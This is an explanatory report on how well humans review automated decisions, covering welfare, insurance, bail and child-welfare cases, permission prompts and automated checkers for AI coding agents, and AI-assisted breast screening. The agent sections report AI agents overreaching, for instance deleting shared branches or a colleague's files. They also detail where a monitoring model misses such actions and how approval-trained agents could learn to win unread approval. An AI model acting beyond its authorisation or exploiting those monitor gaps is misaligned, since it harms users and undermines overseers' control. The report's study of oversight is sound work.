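| B | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| C | 200 | 2 | 8 | 206 |

A manager who sees only a low override rate can't tell whether the system is accurate and the reviewers are careful, the reviewers approve almost everything, or they change decisions more or less at random. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because the system may be poor or the reviewers may be overturning good decisions.

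The override rate is more useful with an independent estimate of the error rate, because reviewers cannot have corrected more decisions than they changed. If 20% of decisions are wrong and reviewers change 1% of all decisions, they correct at most 5% of the errors.

### Poland: clerks who almost never disagreed

Clerks in Polish job centres very rarely overrode their profiling tool, one of the EDPS's cases. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the tool used 24 pieces of data to put each unemployed person into one of three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30% went into the third group, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres had little to offer them. Early statistics indicate that clerks changed the tool's result in just under one case in 100.

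The clerks' circumstances suggest that this was not because the system was accurate. AlgorithmWatch reports that they were short of time and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said that the system should change. The national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third group. Nobody published an error rate, but if even one result in ten was wrong, the clerks could have corrected at most about a tenth of the errors.

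The override rate may also have missed some of the clerks' influence. They entered much of the data themselves, and had to fit a person's account of the main obstacle to finding work into one of 22 set answers. A clerk who wanted a different result could have chosen a different answer, and the system would not have recorded an override. In many offices, the computer's result effectively determined the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment.

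Even a conscientious clerk would have struggled to spot some of the algorithm's faults, because noticing them required both the scoring rules and the statute. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared the algorithm with the legislation behind it, found discrepancies, and traced many of them to choices made by the labour ministry and the employment service. The scoring rules became public only after Panoptykon, a digital rights group, obtained them under freedom of information law.

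Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because parliament, not the government, should have specified which data it could use. Case-by-case review had not stopped the system, but the work of campaigners, auditors and judges led the government to decide to abolish it by December 2019.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

The time reviewers spend on a case can sometimes show whether they looked at it before agreeing with the system, which an override rate can't show. In March 2023 ProPublica, an American non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum published figures from internal documents at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check whether it covered a test or treatment for the diagnosis on the bill. If it didn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Over two months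 in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of work. Nobody can read a patient's file that quickly, and former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed denials in batches without opening the files. One described clicking through 50 in ten seconds. At four minutes each, the denials would have taken 20,000 hours. Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes as the time for deciding a request for approval before treatment, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group. The comparison is rough because those requests may well be more complicated, but some of Cigna's doctors complained that even four minutes was too little to do the job well.

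Review times are more useful for showing that no real review happened than for confirming that one did. If the average had been five minutes, a doctor might still have spent most of it on something else.

Cigna (2023) called such accounts inaccurate. It said that PxDx is simple code-matching software with no artificial intelligence or algorithm, and that the software can't deny anyone care because it checks bills after treatment. In a longer statement, Cigna said that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims checked this way. It added that doctors can correct a code and resubmit a denied claim, and that most patients face no extra cost.

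Even if all of this is true, it doesn't answer the main charge, which concerns the remaining 6%. Cigna says its process ensures that medical directors review claims where the codes don't match, while the former employees say this review consisted of a signature. Whether PxDx counts as AI also makes little difference, because a table of codes can leave a reviewer with nothing to do just as easily as a language model can.

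Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over the use of PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not processed their claims and they had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the court also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits but let them try again.

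But the judge did not dismiss a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to members. Under the insurance plans, a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it could interpret this to permit PxDx. The judge answered that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). This is close to the question of "meaningful" human involvement in UK law, although the judge was interpreting an insurance plan, not setting a general standard.

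The ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did, because at that stage a court generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Cigna (2025) denied wrongdoing in its formal answer. By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed there that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run until March 2027. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

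### What appeals leave out

One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a doctor, appealed to Cigna, which upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. He then went to an independent reviewer, who decided seven months after the test that it had been medically necessary. In a document that ProPublica obtained, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

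Appeals are therefore a poor measure of how often a system is wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed probably exceeds the share of all decisions that are wrong. But most people never appeal, so many errors go uncounted. A lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, has spread the claim that its algorithm has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, notes that the claim was circulating again in September 2026, nearly three years after the suit began. The plaintiffs base the 90% figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, which cannot show how many of the other denials were wrong.

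The same problem affects figures on content moderation, where appeals are the main public record of human review. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users why they removed a post and whether they used automation to decide. Users can complain free of charge to the platform, which may not rely on automation alone to decide the complaint. Most platforms must also publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed, and indicators of the accuracy of their automated tools. Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect these figures in a common format, which makes the figures easier to compare. Reports in that format are due from early 2026.

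Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly. Users complain about 20,000 removals, and the platform restores 10,000 posts, which leaves 40,000 legitimate posts missing. The true error rate is 5%, but a critic could claim 50% because half of the complaints succeeded, and the platform could point out that it reversed only 1% of its removals. To estimate the true rate, someone has to check a random sample of all removals, including ones that nobody complained about.

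Reversals also depend on who hears the complaint. A platform could lower its reversal rate, and make its system appear more accurate, by letting reviewers approve most removals without reading the post.

### Judges who override risk scores

Records are more informative when they show what happened after an override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for the 16% with the highest score for a new arrest, and release for everyone else. Judges could overrule it for any reason. They overruled 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% of all recommendations.

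It is hard to tell whether the judges were right. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed court or committed a new offence. Judges also differ in how many people they release, and a strict judge will see less misconduct even if they are no better at predicting it.

Angelova and colleagues dealt with these problems in three steps. To compare each judge with the algorithm at the same level of strictness, they first took the judge's own release rate, say 80%, and asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores. They then estimated the missing outcomes, using the fact that the court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift. Lenient judges release most defendants with a given score, so their cases are a good guide to what would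 happen if the court released all of them. Finally, they compared this estimate with the misconduct among the people each judge had released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, roughly six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random ones.

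These six judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an override rate would not have identified them. They had no more experience than the others, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to lie in how judges used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

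Judges had little chance to learn anything new about a defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes, with the defendant on a video link. The report included details that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, but a judge who had questioned the defendant might have made better use of them. The study's method also depends on extrapolating from the lenient judges, although other estimation methods gave similar results. The city stopped using this version of the tool when the pandemic began. The main results reappear in the journal version, which Angelova and colleagues published in 2025.

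Selective overriding can also be unfair. Kentucky has used risk scores in bail decisions since 1976. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same risk score, because some decision-makers followed the recommendations more than others.

When a judge agrees with a risk score, the score may not have influenced the decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. Such a case would appear in court records as agreement with the algorithm, even if the judge had already decided and used the score only as justification.

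### Child-welfare workers and the faulty scores

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced the most encouraging evidence. Call workers there decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, it labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

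Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. The error let them study how workers responded to false scores about real children, which no ethics board would have allowed as a deliberate experiment.

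The workers did use the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they followed wrong scores less often than right ones. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool showed as mandatory, and 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault.

Workers did better when the tool underestimated a family's risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those where the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, they were about equally likely to investigate whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. The visits that followed suggest they were right to investigate. In the same range of scores, the county opened a child-welfare case for more than half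 of the underestimated families whom workers chose to investigate, compared with 15% of the others.

This result is better than most laboratory findings on automation bias would predict, though the workers still investigated most of the families that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, catching 43% of these errors. This figure is an imperfect measure of how well they spotted mistakes, because the correct score is itself only a prediction and workers may have had good reasons to investigate a family with a low one. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, which made the errors hard to notice.

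De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers succeeded. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's own data system, where the information was still correct. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. If Bainbridge's argument about fading skills is right, workers who have only ever used the tool might do worse.

A worker who heard an alarming call and looked up a long history of earlier reports could decide to investigate without realising that the score of only 12 was wrong. This protected individual families but did not necessarily reveal the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the data behind each score, but that they might also have trusted those data and stopped checking the original records.

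### Flags without reasons in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is the best-known case of failed human review. From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a model to score childcare-benefit applications for the risk that they were incorrect. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why an application had scored high.

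An official in this position could not find out that nationality had contributed to the flag, so she could not discount it. She could only search the file for mistakes. Childcare benefit required a lot of paperwork, and a long enough search would often turn up a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. If officials search flagged families' files much harder than others, they will find more mistakes in them even if all families make mistakes equally often, and the results will seem to confirm the model.

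Besides using the model, the tax administration applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could cost a family the whole year's benefit, and it wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, some of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021, and that December the country's data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data.

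The AI Act has since introduced a requirement, which does not apply until December 2027, that overseers can interpret a system's output. An unexplained flag would make that requirement hard to meet.

But the lack of an explanation can't fully account for why Dutch officials did so much worse than the workers in Allegheny County, who also saw only a score. The Allegheny workers had to decide for themselves whether a call justified a visit, and they had evidence the tool had never used. The Dutch officials started with files the model had already marked as suspicious. An explanation would have helped them challenge the model's use of nationality, but they would still have been looking for mistakes mainly among the families it had chosen.

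## Approval prompts and automated reviewers in AI agents

Unlike the call workers in Allegheny County, someone who supervises an AI agent often can't look into each case. The agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, mostly for harmless actions, while its user is trying to do other work. By late 2026, the makers of several programming agents offered the option of having a second AI model handle most of these approvals, which changes what people have to check.

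### Too many questions about small things

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, which gives an idea of the workload of reviewing them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which commands to run. A request to approve one command therefore usually concerns a detail that the user had left to the agent.

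Users are much more likely to reject an agent's overall plan than a request for permission to take a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.

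Anthropic thinks a rate of 97% suggests that many people click without reading. As with a low override rate, this isn't proof, because nearly all the commands may have been harmless. Comparing it with the 39% is also unfair, because people often reject a plan to ask for a different one. Still, the contrast makes sense, because users know what they want built and can judge a plan against it, but may have no opinion on the individual commands needed to build it.

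People's efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of approval fatigue. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (a few reports had both problems). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. People mostly report agents that have done damage, so the analysis can't show how often approval works.

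Some tools try to reduce prompts by learning from past answers. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who has approved the same request 20 times may want the agent to stop asking, or may have stopped reading the prompts.

### Approving less and interrupting more

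Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how supervision changes with experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting on an instruction and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when something needs correcting. It argues that a law requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

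The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people are watching for danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also notes that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Interruptions per action may even have fallen. In the 400,000-session analysis, each instruction led to about five actions for novices at the task and about 12 for experts. If new and experienced users of the tool differed by as much, new users' 5% of turns interrupted would equal one interruption per 100 actions, and experienced users' 9% would equal one per 133. This is only a rough check, because expertise in a task differs from months of using Claude Code, but it shows how much the conclusion depends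 on counting by turn.

Interviews suggest that developers rarely watch programming agents closely as they run. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used these agents regularly. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the results afterwards. They seldom monitored it in real time, and when they did they mostly glanced at the log. Most of their effort went into planning and the final review, and it varied with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line that would join a larger system, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

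The developers took shortcuts in the final review. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of its work, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They also trusted the agent in areas they knew little about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit".

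Dhanorkar and colleagues call these necessary adaptations, and each works when its assumption holds, but the assumptions can fail together. An agent that misunderstands a request may write a plan, code and tests that all contain the same misunderstanding, so the plan looks sensible and the tests pass. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. People who leave today's agents running for hours may supervise them differently, though they seem unlikely to read more of the output.

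### How auto mode decides

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August it became the default for individual subscribers and small teams, and by November Anthropic's documentation listed it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on nearly every kind of account. On the same page, Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

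An action goes through up to five steps:

1. **Rules.** Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project, where the user can usually undo a change. Users can add rules of their own, but auto mode suspends any that would let the agent run whatever program it likes, because the most dangerous commands would then skip the later steps.
2. **A fast filter.** For other actions, a model answers yes or no without reasoning first. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
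3. **A slower check.** If the filter flags an action, the model examines the same material again and reasons before it answers.
4. **A refusal.** If the slower check also says no, the agent learns that the action is blocked and looks for a safer way to do the job.
5. **A handover.** After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The checker in steps 2 and 3 receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's prose or, in the original design, its tool results. Anthropic withholds the prose so that the agent can't argue for an action, for instance by claiming the user has already agreed to it. In Anthropic's tests, adding prose and tool results made the checker worse at catching overreach. It missed the least overreach when given only the actions, but then it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

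Withholding results from the checker can leave it without information it needs to judge an action. If the agent cancels a computing job by its number, the checker may be unable to identify the job's owner, because the owner's name appeared only in a withheld result.

The handover is a small safe mode triggered by a count of blocks. Suppose an agent makes three dangerous attempts in a row and the checker catches 83% of such attempts, as it did in the March tests. If the checker's mistakes are independent, it will block all three 57% of the time, and in the other 43% at least one attempt will get through before anyone is alerted. Similar attempts probably succeed or fail together, so the real figure could be well above or below 43%. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a well-behaved agent would also reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions.

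Often nobody is there to take over. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's documentation from November, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still does not happen. A long overnight job is less likely to stop for a trivial reason, but the operator loses a signal that something may be wrong.

### What the March error rates mean

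Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The company also tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached and an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The checker let 17% of these actions through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In one example of this kind of overreach, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches, which are parallel versions of the code, and the agent began deleting them from the shared server.

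In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared record of earlier changes. Anthropic had not found a change to the checker's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

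Anthropic also published error rates for the fast filter alone, so readers can see what the slower check adds.

| | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| Filter and slower check | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |

The full process catches about eight of the ten but makes about 48 blocks in total, so about five in six blocks are mistakes. This is tolerable because after a mistaken block the agent usually needs only one more attempt and does not interrupt the user.

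Compared with the fast filter alone, adding the slower check prevents 809 needless blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action. By the reasoning behind the threshold rule, this is worthwhile only if a dangerous action does less harm than about 780 needless blocks. That is probably true on a hobby project, but an operator whose agent can change a hospital's live database might reasonably prefer the fast filter alone and accept the delays. The figure of 780 is based on one action in 1,000 being dangerous. If it were one in 10,000, the slower check would be worthwhile for harms up to ten times as large.

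### People against the checker

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic reports that 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode's checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

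The checker blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the checker allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the checker alone. If the testers had caught the checker's 116 misses at the same rate as commands overall, they would have stopped about 16 of them instead of six. People added little protection beyond the checker, perhaps because the commands it missed were also harder for them to spot.

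Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed level. At 5%, reviewing every command is very hard to justify. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds, review saves time only if the damage from a dangerous command would take more than about 28 hours to fix.

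Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall, but part of the fall may be due to differences in who was still answering after many prompts. People who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the number of prompts before the dangerous one.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which supports a change that lets customers use more of its product. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke, whereas a developer with a live database might well read commands more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which may have helped them catch more. The comparison also omits how many safe commands each side refused. These factors are unlikely to account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6% is a poor estimate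 of what a careful engineer would catch on her own system.

Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the severity, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode would show a lower harmful share even if its sessions were no safer.

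People did much better in an experiment with fewer and plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and files. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Judging from the reported figures, people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach. An automated check blocked about 54%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

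The conditions were unusually favorable for human reviewers. More than a third of the actions were overreach, the prompts used everyday terms, and reviewing the whole day took 18 clicks. Such conditions are rare with real agents, but the result is a good reason not to treat 13.6% as a fixed limit on human attention.

It also helps explain why Anthropic, despite its results, still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). This would be bad advice if people always caught only one dangerous command in seven, but it makes sense if such changes are rare enough for someone to read each one properly. That requires sending that person very little else to review.

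### Whether agents wear down their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these failures follow from how developers design agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". (Passi also worked on the developer study.) Users have to pursue their own goals and supervise the agent at the same time. They get plans, reasoning and tool results faster than they can read them, and the interface asks for their approval without helping them catch up with what is going on. They also lose the skills they no longer practise, as Bainbridge warned.

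Developers often use people's approvals to evaluate an agent or train its next version, a step Bainbridge could not have foreseen. Suppose a tired user approves a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour similar plans, and the next user will find it even easier to approve without thinking. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval as a substitute for correct work.

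One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to assess, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that reading an explanation takes the same attention that long supervision wears out. A third is that better-aligned agents will not need supervision. They answer that training on human preferences can't be relied on to fix the problem if the people giving the preferences have stopped looking closely.

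The evidence for this argument is uneven. The fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if attention fades within a session. The paper's evidence for lasting loss of skill comes largely from first-hand accounts and studies of other kinds of automation and AI use. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a possibility and do not measure it. A developer could weaken the loop by independently checking a sample of approved actions before training on the approvals.

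Auto mode spares people most of the prompts that tire them, but users who rarely see a command will get little practice at judging one. The same loop could also develop with the automated checker if a developer rewarded agents for getting actions past it.

### What is left for people

Deciding what the agent may do is one job that software can't take over. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague instructions. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the LLM-based permission checker approved.

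Across the three products, the checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, and blocked between 10% and 37% of legitimate ones. Claude Code's checker approved the smallest share of out-of-scope actions, 13 of 24 during the tasks, but it was inconsistent. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions twice, it approved 10 one time and 16 the other.

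These rates are far worse than Anthropic's 17% and 0.4%, mainly because the tests were different. Anthropic measured false alarms on everyday work, most of which looks nothing like a dangerous action. Yang and colleagues tested deletions, restarts and cancellations, where a legitimate action and an overreaching one may differ only in who owns the file. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke did not appear in the request or in earlier tool results, so no checker, however capable, could have known it.

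The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete. On those 132 actions, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts. The share of tasks that Claude Code left in the correct final state rose from 25% to 94%.

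Using a stronger model as the checker was much less effective. It did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused every request for a slower check, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On another set of tasks, the stronger model blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23.

A clear limit works only if a checker enforces it. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. Even with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. Operators should decide in advance whether missing permission is reason enough to block an action.

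Writing good limits is harder than this experiment suggests. Yang and colleagues took theirs from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. In Yan's experiment, one group wrote its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data). They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was running. They then approved most of the overreaching actions and blocked about 40%, 20 percentage points less than people who had no rules and were asked to approve each action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, 133 had a person's explicit approval.

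An organisation can do some of this work for individual users. A manager at the invented council could write one rule, applied in every session, that no agent may change a payment without a named caseworker's approval. In Claude Code, a user can tell the agent in conversation not to publish anything, and the checker will treat that as a limit. But Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, and recommends a formal rule for anything that must hold. Users can also set rules that force a prompt for chosen actions, even in auto mode. For example, a user could review releases to customers herself and leave everything else to the checker.

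Users who can overrule a good checker may approve most of the dangerous actions it blocks. Suppose Claude Code sent every blocked action straight to the user, and users refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. In the example with ten dangerous actions, the checker would block about eight, and the user would then approve about seven of those. Users might take more care over 48 warnings than over thousands of routine prompts, but they would also learn that five in six warnings are false. Auto mode largely avoids this problem by sending a block back to the agent first. For a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, the user can only override the block by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

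When a prompt does reach a person, they need to know what the action would accomplish. Deleting one copy of a file may be harmless unless the agent has already deleted the others. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a screen that restates what the user wanted and shows the combined effect of the steps so far. People who used it decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions than people who had the same evidence as a log, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals.

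Dangerous actions that nobody blocks are the hardest to find. In the example, fewer than two dangerous actions remain among the roughly 9,950 that went ahead, so an auditor who read 200 at random would have about a 3% chance of finding one. She would do better to start with the actions that are hardest to reverse, such as deletions and messages to people outside the organisation, and to ask the people affected whether anything has gone missing.

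## Which arrangements have been shown to improve human review

The strongest evidence that an organisation can improve human review comes from the Swedish breast-screening trial, in which an AI system decided which images needed a second reader. Researchers have also run experiments on warnings, confidence signals and making people judge before they see the machine's answer. There are good arguments for other remedies, such as regular practice without the machine, but no one has tested them in a trial.

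### A second reader for the riskiest images

In the trial, known as MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software called Transpara scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read images that scored 1 to 9, and the usual two read those that scored 10. About a tenth of the women should have scored 10 under the software's calibration, but only 7.2% did.

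Radiologists could see the score from the start. At scores of 8 or above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to finish their own reading before turning on the marks. The software also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of cases, and radiologists were told to recall those women for tests unless the flag was obviously a false alarm.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists using AI found 338 cancers among about 53,000 women, while radiologists without it found 262 among about as many. The number of false positives was nearly the same (772 with AI and 765 without), but screening with AI took 61,248 readings, compared with 109,692 without it.

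An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*) shows why the second reading often added little for the time it took. The last column of the table below assumes 50 readings an hour and excludes meetings about difficult cases.

| AI score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer found |
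|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | About 33 minutes |

Under the standard arrangement, second readers would have spent another 600 hours on the women in the top row. Lång and colleagues estimated the time saved at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 readings an hour, but did not measure it.

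The latest results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with the AI and 93 without it. That 12% fall could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did.

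The trial also found that screening with the AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. But this figure rises whenever radiologists find more cancers, including any that would never have caused harm. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with the AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have come to light at a later screening or not at all. The trial gives stronger evidence that a screening programme can cut its reading by almost half without missing many more cancers.

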